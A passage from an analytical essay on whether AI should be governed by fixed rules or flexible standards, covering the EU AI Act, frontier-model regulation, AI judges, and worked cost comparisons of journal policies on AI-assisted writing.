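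He would also have regulators look at performance and leave the method to companies. To prevent biased lending, for example, a regulator should require lenders to validate that their credit scores are accurate for every group that discrimination law protects, instead of requiring them to train their scoring models on diverse data.

On this view, existing law already covers many of the harms people fear from AI. An employer may not discriminate in hiring, whether a manager or a program picks the candidates. Some lawyers make the same argument about court rules, which already make them responsible for what they file. Castro adds that laws about AI can distract from a larger problem. Banning police from using facial recognition would prevent the wrongful arrests that the technology causes, but not wrongful arrests with other causes.

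The Center for Data Innovation, which published Castro's paper, is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund. Those companies have an interest in facing fewer laws specific to AI. That is a reason to examine the argument closely, though it could still be right.

The comparison with the guard ignores scale. A guard checks people at one door and forgets most of them by evening, while a network of cameras could identify everyone in a city and keep the records, so people might reasonably accept the guard and object to the cameras.

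Existing duties can also be harder to enforce when a machine makes the decision. Herbosch says the output of machine-learning systems is largely unpredictable and often effectively impossible to explain, even for their developers. A rejected job applicant can ask a manager to explain the decision, but the developer of a screening program may have no explanation to give. Herbosch still wants to build on established law, adding a few narrow safeguards such as robust documentation and clear accountability. He expects these to provide most of the safety with little harm to innovation.

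Rules, as well as standards, can treat people and machines alike. A regulator could set a fixed limit on how much a lender's error rate may differ between groups, and a journal could reject every paper that cites a nonexistent source. Castro's argument counts against tool bans, but it gives little support for judging each case afterwards.

Tool bans also burden some people more than others. When a journal bans AI, a fluent native speaker loses little, but a Turkish chemist with good results and halting English may lose the only help she can afford, while a better-funded rival can pay a human editor for the same corrections. (Teachers face a related problem with students who write in a second language.) A journal could exempt language help from its ban, but its editors would then have to judge whether an author used AI to polish the text or to draft it.

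### Ebers on weighing risk and benefit

The AI Act is supposed to impose stricter requirements where the risk is higher. Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, supports that aim but argues that important parts of the Act do not follow it. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Ebers thinks regulators should then weigh that risk against the system's benefits, including what society would lose by not using it, but he finds that the Act omits this step.

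Ebers gives the example of medical AI. Some opaque systems, such as deep neural networks, are much more accurate than systems whose reasoning a doctor can follow. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer argue that the benefits of an opaque device outweigh its risks. The AI Act also applies to some of these devices, and Ebers says it is unclear whether manufacturers can make the same argument under it.

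Ebers also objects to how the Act identifies high-risk systems. One of its annexes lists uses in particular sectors, and a system with a listed use is presumed high-risk even if it is fairly harmless. Ebers says the list often covers tools that find duplicates in a dataset or improve the language of a text. Providers can rebut the presumption by showing that an exemption applies, but they have to document it, and much of Ebers's complaint is that this burden falls on them.

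The list is also under-inclusive. A robot that talks with elderly people in care, or an app that gives advice on exercise and diet, may escape the high-risk duties because it does not legally count as a medical device. Ebers thinks such products can still endanger people's physical and mental health.

He calls the categories largely arbitrary, the result of a political compromise. When the European Commission proposed the law, it admitted that "robust and representative evidence" of harm from AI was scarce, and the Council and Parliament later added items with little or no justification. This is a fair criticism of the list, but anyone judging systems one at a time would have had the same scarce evidence and needed it for every system. Providers could judge their own systems, but they would be assessing products they want to sell. Regulators would be more independent, but many EU countries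 were late even in appointing one.

Ebers believes that the Commission can fix many of the problems through guidelines and amendments to the list. In his paper, he acknowledges support from the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. CCIA publicised the study in a press release, *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024).

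Other critics think the Act already involves too much weighing. Leufer and Hidvegi, in *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, argue that the EU undermined human rights protection by moving away from the rights-based approach of its data protection law. Ebers agrees to a surprising extent, writing that violations of fundamental rights do not fit on a scale from trivial to serious, and that even immense harm to individuals can be dismissed when risk is analyzed across a whole society.

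Suppose a welfare office's software saves millions but wrongly cuts off a few hundred families. A regulator who compares total harms and benefits might approve it, but one who asks whether the office violated anyone's rights might reject it. Ebers's case for weighing harms against benefits is therefore much stronger for a tool that finds duplicate records than for one that decides who gets welfare.

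### How people behave under a vague duty

A standard is useful only if people can reasonably guess what it requires. Under Korobkin's "reasonable speed" law, some people drive too fast without realising it, and others drive far more slowly than safety requires because they fear breaking the law. If people dislike risk, the second group will be larger. A doctoral student who could face expulsion for failing to use AI "responsibly" may avoid even a grammar checker. In that case, the standard prevents more harmless use than a ban that clearly exempted grammar checkers would.

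Korobkin, however, reports experiments in which people read the facts of a lawsuit and played either the plaintiff or the defendant. Each side thought the facts favoured it. Drivers with this self-serving bias will tend to find their own speed reasonable, so a vague law will deter less conduct, both harmless and harmful, than one might expect.

Korobkin does not say which effect is stronger, but it probably depends on what people stand to gain or lose. A company that hopes to earn millions from a product has a strong incentive to interpret "responsible" generously, while the student would gain little from corrected commas and could lose a degree.

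The people who apply a standard have biases too. Once they know something went wrong, they tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. An author might check forty references carefully and miss one that a model invented. An editor who learns of the mistake will be inclined to call the checking careless, although the same checking might have satisfied her if all forty had been real. Authors who expect this will be more cautious than they need to be. Korobkin says even trained and experienced decision-makers find hindsight bias hard to overcome. He suggests it may sometimes be possible to keep the outcome from them until they have decided what conduct was reasonable. A university panel could read an account of how a student used AI and judge that use before learning whether the essay contained errors.

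A vague duty can also be expensive to comply with. In another of Korobkin's examples, a manufacturer wants to dump a by-product in a landfill near some houses, and the law permits this "where reasonable". The manufacturer may have to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the cost of the alternatives. If the law requires only what is normal in the industry, the manufacturer can look at what its competitors do. That kind of standard is cheaper to comply with, but it is harder to use where customs around AI are still forming. Freelance translators, unlike large companies, usually can't pay lawyers to predict what a regulator will accept and to argue the point if they guess wrong.

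Korobkin expects standards to work better when the people who follow them and the people who apply them agree on what the vague words mean. An author from another country, writing in her third language, may not know how much help an English-speaking editor considers acceptable. She could gain a lot from using AI, but a general duty of responsibility may not give her the confidence to use it. A rule that authors may use AI to correct their English would be more useful to her.

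## The case for mixed designs

A journal could adopt a rule that lets the author who writes in her third language use AI to correct her English, and still hold all authors to a general duty to take responsibility for the rest. Such combinations are common, and their supporters think the main question is how to mix rules and standards. There are four basic designs, which differ in who decides what and when.

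### A general duty with fixed prohibitions

A journal might hold authors responsible for everything they submit and also ban citing nonexistent sources or listing a chatbot as an author. The journal sets these two bans before anyone submits, leaving an editor to judge everything else paper by paper. The editor can check the bans first, because that is quick, and consider the harder question of responsibility only for papers that pass. On a larger scale, the AI Act similarly combines the bans in Article 5 with duties to manage risk.

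Authors may wrongly treat the list as complete. If the journal names two forbidden practices, an author who thinks of a third may conclude that the editors considered it and decided to allow it. Lawmakers often deal with this by adding "and the like". Parchomovsky and Stein (2015) treat the result as a distinct legal form, a catalog, in which a residual category follows the specific items and lets courts add similar ones. A student learns more from "No essay generators, paraphrasing tools and the like" than from "no inappropriate tools", and a teacher can still apply it to next year's products. But the student has to work out what the listed tools have in common and decide whether a grammar checker shares it.

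### A ban with permission on request

In one mixed design, the institution bans a use for everyone, but a person can apply for an exception before acting. An official judges the request, usually under a standard such as "good cause", and may attach conditions. Everyone who doesn't apply remains under the plain ban. NetBSD, an open source operating system, has a clause like this for AI-generated code.

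A rebuttable presumption lets an author use AI first and justify it afterward. Under a permission scheme, she knows whether she may use it before she does the work, and the institution has to judge only the people who ask. Having to apply discourages people with weak reasons, but it may also discourage people with good reasons and little time. A slow office can also effectively refuse a request by not answering before the deadline.

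Officials may also prefer to refuse everybody. Law & Liberty's *When to Break the Rules* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts on the "classic rejoinder of bureaucrats" that an exception for one person would mean an exception for everybody. Roberts was criticising the argument, but it has some merit when applicants are alike. If six hundred students ask to use the same dictation software for the same reason, a university that approves one request can hardly refuse the others, so it would do better to rewrite the ban.

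### A safe harbour

A safe harbour adds a fixed list of steps to a standard. Anyone who takes all the steps counts as having met the standard. Someone who ignores the list hasn't broken any rule, but may have to persuade an official that what they did instead met the standard.

Suppose a university requires students to use AI responsibly, and says in advance that a student who saves her drafts, keeps a record of her prompts and marks every AI-written passage has done so. If a student takes another approach, a panel decides later whether it was responsible. This would help a doctoral student who is afraid to use a grammar checker because the requirement is vague, and it would leave others free to find better methods.

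EU law has a version of this for products. A company that follows technical standards from officially appointed bodies benefits from a "presumption of conformity" with the law (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, *From Principles to Rules*, 2024). The arrangement depends on those bodies finishing the standards, which is why late standards helped to delay the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems.

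A list can also protect people who follow it and still cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests but polluted far more on the road, and Schuett and colleagues mention the scandal as an example of gaming a rule. An institution can withdraw the protection from anyone who knew that the listed steps weren't working, but then it has to judge what people knew. An optional list also tends to become compulsory in practice, because few lawyers will advise a client to give up its protection.

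### A standard that hardens

An institution can also start with a bare standard and let its own decisions fill in the content. Schauer's *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) explains that giving reasons has this effect because a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he would carry one on other days when rain is forecast. When a California court rejected a father's claim over a sand pile that had killed his son, it explained why sand piles in general did not fall under the doctrine he relied on, and so in effect made a rule for every later sand pile.

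Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, since other people will rely on it. A university panel might punish a student for having a model summarise articles she never opened, on the grounds that students must read what they cite. Later students then know about this requirement, which she did not. The first students bear most of the uncertainty, and later ones benefit only if the panel publishes its reasons and sticks to them.

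A higher authority can prevent this hardening. *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) discusses *Florida v. Harris*, in which Florida's highest court had listed the records that police must produce to show that a drug-sniffing dog is reliable, including records of its training and field performance. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this "strict evidentiary checklist" and told judges to consider all the circumstances. Coenen calls a standard "permissive" if lower courts may develop rules under it and "mandatory" if they may not. A mandatory standard avoids checklists that fit some cases badly, but it also stops lower courts from experimenting, so the higher court learns less from them. A university that wants its AI standard to become clearer over time should therefore tell its departments that they may write rules under it.

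### Schuett and colleagues on frontier AI

Schuett and colleagues apply this thinking to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They call standards "principles" and place them on a spectrum with specific rules. They would decide separately how specific each requirement should be, since a law can be precise about what companies must report and vague about how they must keep a model safe.

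Rules can be made more detailed at three levels. Legislators pass laws, agencies issue regulations under those laws, and bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write voluntary technical standards. Each level is normally more specific than the one above it. A law might require frontier models to be safe, a regulation might require tests for dangerous abilities before release, and a technical standard might describe the tests.

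Four questions determine how specific a requirement should be at most:

| Question | Answer that favours a specific rule |
| --- | --- |
| How well do people understand the risk? | Experts can trace how the harm would happen and predict how the risk will change |
| Is it clear what behaviour would reduce it? | Best practices exist and work across companies |
| How important is legal certainty? | It matters a lot compared with other aims, such as reducing risk |
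| Do companies' incentives match the public interest? | They diverge, so companies would interpret a vague duty in their own favour |

Policymakers also need to decide who should supply the detail. The choice should depend on which body has the expertise and information, how often the requirement will need updating, and how quickly each body can update it. It should also depend on whether the body's incentives are sound and whether a higher body can supervise it. If industry dominates a technical committee, for example, the regulator may want to keep more of the work for itself.

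Schuett and colleagues applied the framework to nine safety practices from a 2023 British government paper. They concluded that most requirements should stay fairly abstract for now, even in technical standards. A law could require each developer to specify in a policy which dangerous abilities would trigger stronger safeguards or a pause, but leave the choice of those capability thresholds to the developer. Requirements to test models should also stay loose, because uncovering a model's hidden abilities takes skill and inside knowledge that company staff have and officials mostly lack. For misuse, a technical standard could set a target for how well a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and let the developer choose the method. Reporting is an exception, since regulators can already specify the categories of information they want.

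They advise policymakers to start with high-level principles, have regulators and outside experts closely monitor how companies meet them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. Developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before release. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. As best practices emerge, the requirements should become more like rules.

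Much of the argument by Schuett and colleagues depends on the assumption that officials can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. That is plausible for paperwork and security controls, but less clear for tests of dangerous abilities, where an official has to know whether the company's testers missed something. If officials can't tell, a general duty amounts to letting companies regulate themselves. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong. They are also unsure whether one of the assumptions favors principles or rules, because developers whose interests differ from the public's might abuse a vague principle, but might equally follow the letter of a precise rule and ignore its purpose.

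American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction from the one they recommend. It began with detailed rules, which were burdensome and did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and it relied more on principles from the 1990s. But unlike AI regulators, nuclear regulators started out with more relevant expertise than the industry had.

Frontier AI laws now do much of what the first recommendation proposes, though not necessarily because of it. The EU had already passed the AI Act when Schuett and colleagues made the recommendation. The Act gives providers of the most capable models broad duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 adds detail, and companies may rely on it to show that they comply, which makes it a loose safe harbour. California's frontier AI law of September 2025 requires large developers to write, publish and follow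 their own safety frameworks.

Building up regulators has gone less well. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that required the US technical standards agency to develop guidance on evaluating AI. The European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Regulators therefore have little experience on which to base more specific rules.

### Why rules and standards converge

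In *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003), Schauer argued that rules and standards become more alike in use, because officials soften rules that give results they dislike and develop rules of thumb for applying standards. He returned to how standards become more rule-like in *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards* (2005).

A speed limit becomes a standard in practice if police stop only the speeding drivers who seem dangerous, or if judges excuse speeding too freely. If the law instead required a "reasonable" speed and police patrolled every day, drivers would soon learn roughly what speed gets them stopped.

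A tool ban can lose its clarity in the same way. Suppose a journal rejects every paper with AI-generated text in the first year of its ban. By the third year, its editors ignore grammar corrected by AI and have quietly accepted an AI-translated paper or two. The instructions to authors still prohibit all AI-generated text, but in effect the editors reject only the text that bothers them. Authors who know the editors will learn this, while a newcomer who follows the instructions will do without help that her competitors are using. The journal could avoid this by enforcing the ban as written or by publishing exceptions as it makes them.

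Weak enforcement may reduce compliance with a ban faster than compliance with a standard. Almendares and Gilbert (2021) show in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* that when a state fails to enforce a rule, people get a fairly clear signal that it lacks the capacity, and some of them start breaking the rule. A failure to enforce a standard is harder to interpret, because officials may have thought the conduct was acceptable, so people may keep complying even when nobody has the resources to enforce it. This matters for an institution that cannot enforce a ban on AI tools, although the uncertainty that sustains compliance also makes some people too cautious.

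Rules and standards tend to converge, but not always. Filing deadlines stay strict for decades because officials see little reason to bend them and people can easily notice when they do. A ban on AI in a two-hour exam will probably loosen less than a ban on AI in all coursework, which gives teachers far more cases in which they would rather not enforce it.

### Machines that write the rule for each case

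Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predicted that technology would make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would state a broad aim, and machines would translate it into simple commands covering every situation. A person facing a legal choice would receive the command that applied, which they call a micro-directive. Under a law that required safe driving, a dashboard might show a speed limit of 58 on a dry morning and 41 in the rain. The driver would know the limit in advance, as with a rule, and it would suit the conditions, as with a standard.

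Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that cheaper computing favours standards instead. The main disadvantage of standards is that people can't be sure how a court will apply them, and better legal search and prediction reduce that uncertainty. The two forecasts are more alike than they look, since in both of them people use a machine to find out what a broad law requires before they act. An important difference is whether the machine's answer binds anyone. If a journal lets authors run drafts through a model and promises to abide by the result, "use AI responsibly" has become a rule in Kaplow's sense, though nobody has written it down. If editors can overrule the model, its result is only a prediction of what they will decide.

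Kaplow described the traditional trade-off as one in which rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply. Cheap AI judgment mainly reduces the cost of applying standards. A teacher with a hundred essays could have a model read every student's notes and drafts, which she would never have time to do herself. The American Arbitration Association has already developed a platform for AI-driven arbitration, and such systems promise to be dramatically cheaper, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture by the law professor Eric Posner. So an institution that chose a ban only because judging each case took too much time or money has a reason to reconsider it.

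Two experiments provide some evidence on how well AI models judge cases. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas sympathy had some effect on the judges. In his lecture, Posner also described an experiment on which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made legal or factual errors, but the models made no mistakes.

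A model that applies standards as rigidly as rules should appeal to anyone who shares Schauer's worry about the persuasive applicant in the room. Posner is wary of such rigidity, pointing out that law students also apply the law rigidly and that few people would want them as judges. Institutions often adopt a standard so that somebody will notice unusual circumstances, and a model that treats every standard like a rule may miss them.

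Models can also estimate what ordinary people consider reasonable. Arbel (2025) used them to repeat three studies of lay judgment, with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. In both the human and the simulated decisions, negligence depended more on what people normally do than on whether a precaution was worth its cost, the reverse of what textbooks teach. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren's *Majoritarian Signals* (2026) suggests that courts could use such majority views, after careful scrutiny, as evidence of what an open-ended standard means. The method seems less suited to a standard like "responsible use of AI", because customs are changing quickly and models learn them from existing text.

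Other scholars want courts to be more cautious. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that language models are not yet fit for judges' chambers, and Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, warn against relying on a chatbot's answer about what a legal text means. Even a model that makes fewer mistakes than people can make them in a worse pattern. A hundred journal editors will err in different directions, so an author whom one of them treats unfairly can try another journal. If every journal uses the same model and it misclassifies dictated prose as careless writing, an author who dictates will face the same error at each one.

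Opacity is harder to fix by improving accuracy. Posner says that models produce plausible legal arguments, but that it isn't clear whether those arguments led to the decision. That would interfere with how standards harden into rules, since a published reason helps the next person only if it predicts the next decision. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman also worry that judges will rely on models uncritically, and think better interfaces could reduce the problem. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen reject the idea that models make judging objective, since a judge who consults one still has to choose the model and word the question.

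People can also game a system that gives its decisions in advance. An author with access to the editors' model can keep revising a paper until it passes, much as a neighbour can keep his stereo just below a noise limit. Keeping the model secret makes this harder, but authors then lose the advance notice that made the system attractive.

Another difficulty with micro-directives is that somebody must define their aim. People who agree on "safe driving" may disagree about how much delay to accept to prevent one injury. A legislature can leave that question open in a vague law, but somebody has to settle it before a machine can choose between speed limits of 41 and 42.

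### What exceptions cost

The main objection to mixed designs is that exceptions bring back the work and discretion that the rule was supposed to remove. Suppose a journal bans AI-generated text to save its editors from judging each use, and then adds "unless the author has a good reason". For every suspicious paper, an editor now has to establish both whether the author used AI and whether the reason was good. A pure ban would require answering only the first question, and a pure duty of responsibility mostly the second, so the mixed design can take more work than either.

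California's three-strikes law of 1994 shows how much discretion an exception can restore. It set a minimum sentence of 25 years to life for a further felony by someone with two serious or violent convictions, but prosecutors and judges could disregard an earlier conviction in the interests of justice. A defendant who met every condition therefore could not tell from the statute whether he would receive that sentence.

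Replacing a vague exception with a list of precise ones helps only up to a point, because every item adds a boundary to argue about. Kennedy's separate legal ages have the same problem.

The objection applies more to some of the four designs than to others. A safe harbour reduces the amount of judging, because officials can stop once they find that someone followed the list. A general duty with fixed prohibitions also needs less judging than the duty alone. The objection is strongest against a ban with permission on request, where its force depends on how many people ask. If 20 of a journal's 1,000 authors apply, the editors make 20 judgments and the ban covers the rest. If 600 apply, the editors are in effect applying a case-by-case standard. Before deciding whether to offer permission, they could ask last year's authors whether they would have applied.

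## A cost comparison that shows where the positions part

The number of cases also affects whether a rule is worth writing. In Kaplow's trade-off, a rule costs more to draft than a standard but slightly less to apply in each case, so with enough cases it becomes cheaper overall.

Suppose a journal's editors need 200 hours to write a policy that says exactly which uses of AI they allow, and 20 hours to agree on "authors must use AI responsibly". Applying the precise policy takes 0.1 hours per submission and applying the vague one takes a full hour. For *n* submissions, the rule costs 200 + 0.1*n* hours and the standard costs 20 + *n*. The two are equal when

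*n* = (extra drafting cost) / (saving per case) = 180 / 0.9 = 200.

A journal with 1,000 submissions a year reaches that number of cases in about ten weeks, while one with 40 a year needs five years. By then, its editors will probably have had to rewrite the policy because the tools have changed. The relevant *n* is therefore the number of cases that come up before the rule goes out of date.

Some institutions are slow to replace a rule even when they know it is outdated. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how American agencies increasingly avoid rulemaking because the procedure has become complex and legally risky. His point applies less to a journal, whose editors can change their instructions at one meeting.

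Authors also spend time interpreting a policy. If each of 1,000 authors needs 6 minutes to find out what the precise policy allows, but 30 minutes to guess what "responsibly" means, the precise policy saves them 400 hours a year. That is more than the extra time needed to draft it, even if the editors never investigate anyone.

Not everyone looks up the law, and Eric Posner, in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, goes through the different cases in Kaplow's model. If nobody would look up either a rule or a standard, lawmakers only have to compare the cost of writing a rule with the expected cost of enforcing a standard, and a standard is cheaper when accidents are rare. If people would look up a rule but wouldn't pay a lawyer to predict how a court will apply a standard, a rule has the added advantage that people know what the law requires and so take better precautions.

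### Adding errors and evasion

The threshold of 200 submissions depends on the rule and the standard leading to equally good decisions. Diver adds the costs of evasion and wrong results, which can change the comparison. He warns that making a rule clearer may only replace mistakes in applying it with mistakes in specifying it.

In an example with invented numbers, a journal receives 1,000 submissions a year. If it had no policy, 160 authors would use AI soundly, perhaps to correct their English, and 40 would use it harmfully, perhaps by including references made up by a model. The other 800 wouldn't use it. Each harmful paper the journal publishes wastes 50 hours of its readers' time. An author loses 5 hours for each sound use that the author gives up or the journal blocks.

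Under a tool ban, 60% of the would-be users obey and work by hand. The other 80 (64 sound users and 16 harmful ones) hide their use, and the journal catches 10% of them.

- Checks take 0.1 hours per submission, or 100 hours.
- Of the 16 harmful papers, 14.4 get through, which costs 720 hours.
- Authors give up 96 sound uses and the journal blocks another 6.4, which costs 512 hours.

The total is 1,332 hours.

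Under a standard, everyone who wants to use AI does so, and an editor spends an hour reviewing each submission, which takes 1,000 hours in all. Editors miss 20% of the harmful papers, so 8 get through, which adds 400 hours. They also wrongly reject 8 sound AI-assisted papers, or 5% of them, which adds 40 hours. The total is 1,440 hours.

| | Editors' time | Harm to readers | Sound use lost to authors | Total hours |
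| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool ban | 100 | 720 | 512 | 1,332 |
| Standard | 1,000 | 400 | 40 | 1,440 |

The ban saves 108 hours per 1,000 submissions, before counting drafting time. If the ban takes 180 more hours to write, the journal needs 180 / 0.108, or about 1,670 submissions, to recover them, compared with 200 under the simple formula. At 1,000 submissions a year, the ban has to last about 20 months to make up the extra drafting time.

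The two policies also burden different people. An editor who counts only the office's time will strongly prefer the ban, which takes 100 hours rather than 1,000. Authors who use AI soundly will prefer the standard, and so should readers, since fewer harmful papers reach them under it. These groups can disagree about the policy even if they accept the same numbers.

### What reverses the result

Fairly modest changes are enough to remove the ban's lead. If *v* is the value of a sound use in hours, the total in hours is 820 + 102.4*v* for the ban and 1,400 + 8*v* for the standard. The standard's total is lower once *v* is above about 6.1 hours. *v* is well above that for a chemist who would otherwise spend two days on the English of her paper.

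Obedience to the ban matters even more. If only 20% of would-be users obey, 28.8 harmful papers get through and the total loss under the ban is 1,764 hours. With the other numbers unchanged, the ban and the standard result in equal losses when exactly half obey.

Detection has little direct effect. If the journal caught nobody but 60% still obeyed, the ban would take 1,380 hours, still less than the standard. The editors could then drop the checks and save 100 hours, for a total of 1,280. So in this example the checks are worth keeping only if they deter violations. Dropping them would leave the editors worse off only if obedience fell below about 56%.

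Two assumptions flatter the ban. One is that the checks never flag an innocent author. If they flagged 1% of the 920 authors who wrote by hand, about nine people would have to defend themselves each year. If that cost each of them 12 hours, the ban would lose its lead. (Real false accusation rates vary a great deal with the detector and the kind of text.)

The other assumption is that an author who would have used AI harmfully does no harm when writing by hand. This seems doubtful, because someone who doesn't check a model's references may not check their own either. The ban leads 24 such authors to write by hand. If just three of them write papers as harmful as those they would have written with AI, the total under the ban is 1,482 hours, which is more than under the standard.

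Reviews, which take an hour each, account for the largest share of the standard's total hours. If each review took about 53 minutes, the standard's total would equal the ban's. If a model could do each review in six minutes and make the same mistakes as the editors, the standard's total would be 540 hours.

An experiment by Posner and Saran (2026), reported in *Silicon Formalism*, bears on that assumption. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case about a car accident, involving conflicting state laws, that 61 American federal judges had decided in an earlier study. In some versions, a rule required the court to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In others, a standard called for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. GPT-5 followed the law every time under both, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

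But the standard in this experiment had a correct answer. The researchers who designed the case treated the state where both parties lived as the one with the most significant relationship, because precedent supported that answer. In Kaplow's terms, precedent had already turned much of the standard into a rule. Posner and Saran acknowledge that judges who departed from that answer may have been using the discretion a standard gives them. "Responsible use of AI" has little precedent behind it, so a journal shouldn't expect a model to apply it as accurately.

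### Punishing the defect

Suppose the journal instead adopts the fault rule against citing nonexistent sources. Assume that this catches 60% of the harmful papers and rejects 1% of the sound AI-assisted ones, where an otherwise careful author missed one bad reference. Checks take 0.1 hours each, as under the ban, or 100 hours in all. The 16 harmful papers that get through add 800 hours and the 1.6 rejected sound papers add 8, for a total of 908 hours.

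The fault rule lets through slightly more harm than the ban but costs authors almost nothing. It costs less overall than the ban as long as it catches more than about 39% of the harmful papers.

In this example, adding a full review of every paper that passes the reference check would take 974 hours and prevent only 640 hours of harm, so the total would rise to 1,282 hours. The reviews could be worthwhile for a medical journal, where a harmful paper might do much more than 50 hours of damage.

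All this depends on the harm leaving a trace that someone can check, such as an invented reference. A plausible misreading of a real source leaves no such trace. Authors may also adapt by checking their own references before submitting and fixing nothing else. The 60% would then fall over time, although the papers would at least cite real sources.

### When people know their own costs

The example also assumes that the editors know what sound AI use is worth to authors. Authors usually know that far better than editors do. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) analyses what happens when people know their own costs of complying and the regulator doesn't. The paper uses bank capital requirements as its example, but the model applies to any requirement to take a certain amount of care.

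Suppose a regulator must decide whether to make software companies have a person review all AI-written code, and it has to treat every company alike. The paper's figures have no units, so this example multiplies them by 100 and treats them as hours. Each company's review saves outsiders 50 hours. The review takes some companies 10 hours and others 100, and the regulator can't tell which are which. It also doesn't know what share of companies need only 10 hours, and considers every share from none to all equally likely.

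If the regulator uses a rule, it has to decide immediately. It expects a review to take little time at half of the companies, so the average is 55 hours, which is more than the benefit of 50. The best rule is to require nothing, and the gain from regulating is zero.

Under a standard such as "take due care", the companies act first. A company with low costs guesses that many others have low costs too, so it expects the regulator to require reviews and starts doing them. A company with high costs guesses the opposite and waits. The regulator then counts the companies that review their code to learn how many have low costs. If more than 55% do, it requires reviews from everyone, and otherwise it doesn't. Companies that guessed wrong spend 5 hours changing course.

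Even with those adjustment costs, the standard produces an average gain of 7.6 hours per company. The gain falls to 4.6 hours if the regulator knows at the start that shares near one half are more likely than extreme ones. A standard is therefore worth more when the regulator is more uncertain, as many institutions writing AI policies seem to be.

If changing course takes more than the 10 hours that a low-cost company spends on reviews, all companies start out doing the same thing, whatever their costs, so the regulator learns nothing from their initial choices.

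A large company can also try to influence the result. A company that dominates the market may skip the reviews even though they would cost it little, because it knows the regulator won't insist on them later if adding them then would be very expensive. A rule announced in advance avoids this problem. With one company, a standard still does better in a middle range of adjustment costs. The company starts reviewing to avoid a later order, and finds it worth paying to stop only if its costs are high. A regulator that deals with a few frontier AI developers is closer to this situation than a journal with a thousand authors is.

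Kotowski and colleagues assume that the regulator can see what everyone does, enforces the law perfectly and knows how much the extra care benefits others. The first assumption is a problem for AI policies. Under a ban, authors who find AI useful have a reason to hide it, so the editors may never learn whether the ban costs authors 5 hours each or 15. They won't learn this under a standard either unless authors say what they used. A journal that wants to learn from its authors' behaviour therefore needs to require disclosure and convince authors that honest answers won't count against them.

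The paper also suggests a hybrid for cases with more than two levels of care. The regulator could rule out the lowest level from the start, and decide which higher level to require after seeing what companies do. For instance, it could immediately forbid releasing untested AI-written code, and decide later how thorough a human review must be.

### Where the numbers would come from

Eric Posner objects that few institutions know even half of the quantities Kaplow's model requires. To choose the form of a law, lawmakers would have to estimate the probability of accidents, the price of legal advice, the cost of enforcement and more. If they commissioned studies of all this, they would know enough to write the rule themselves and would have no reason to leave the work to a court. A narrower study of which form is cheaper would save effort, but they would first have to decide whether that study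 was worth its cost, then how much effort to put into that decision, and so on with no obvious end. Posner says that in practice legislatures generally imitate earlier laws.

This is less of a problem where an institution makes the same kind of decision thousands of times. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes mass adjudication, such as deciding welfare applications, as a statistical system whose error rates officials could estimate through sampling and appeals. A journal could similarly pick 50 accepted papers at random and check them thoroughly. Appeals alone would distort the estimate, because authors appeal wrongful rejections but never wrongful acceptances.

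Rough estimates are also enough when the result isn't close. In the invented example, the fault rule would still do better than both alternatives even if its checks took four times as long. But a small error in almost any number could reverse the ranking of the ban and the standard, so an editor who has only guesses should not be confident in that ranking.

Posner accepts that models like Kaplow's usefully draw attention to what matters, even when nobody can measure it precisely. For limits on AI, the choice mostly turns on five questions:

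1. **Detection:** Can the institution find out who crossed the line, and how many people will obey if it can't? Diver expects precise rules for offences that are easy to conceal, such as transporting hazardous chemicals unsafely. Precision is less help when an inspector cannot establish the basic fact, as is often true of AI-written text.
2. **Fit between line and harm:** How much harmless conduct does the line forbid, and how much harmful conduct does it allow? Where such mistakes are very costly, Diver favours flexible or intricate rules over simple ones.
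3. **Cost of judgment:** How long does it take to judge a case, and how often do the people judging get it wrong? Among four American agencies that Diver studied, the mine safety regulator had the most cases and also the most precise standard for setting penalties.
4. **Who bears errors:** Do the people who choose the policy pay for its mistakes, or do those costs fall on authors, students or the public?
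5. **Speed of change:** How many cases will the institution decide before new tools make the line obsolete, and how quickly can it draw another?

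## Journals and peer review: can a ban be enforced

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, the *Science* journals banned authors from using text, figures or images from ChatGPT or any other AI tool. Their editor-in-chief, H. Holden Thorp, announced the ban in an editorial, *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author* (2023). A breach would count as scientific misconduct, like plagiarism or altering an image.

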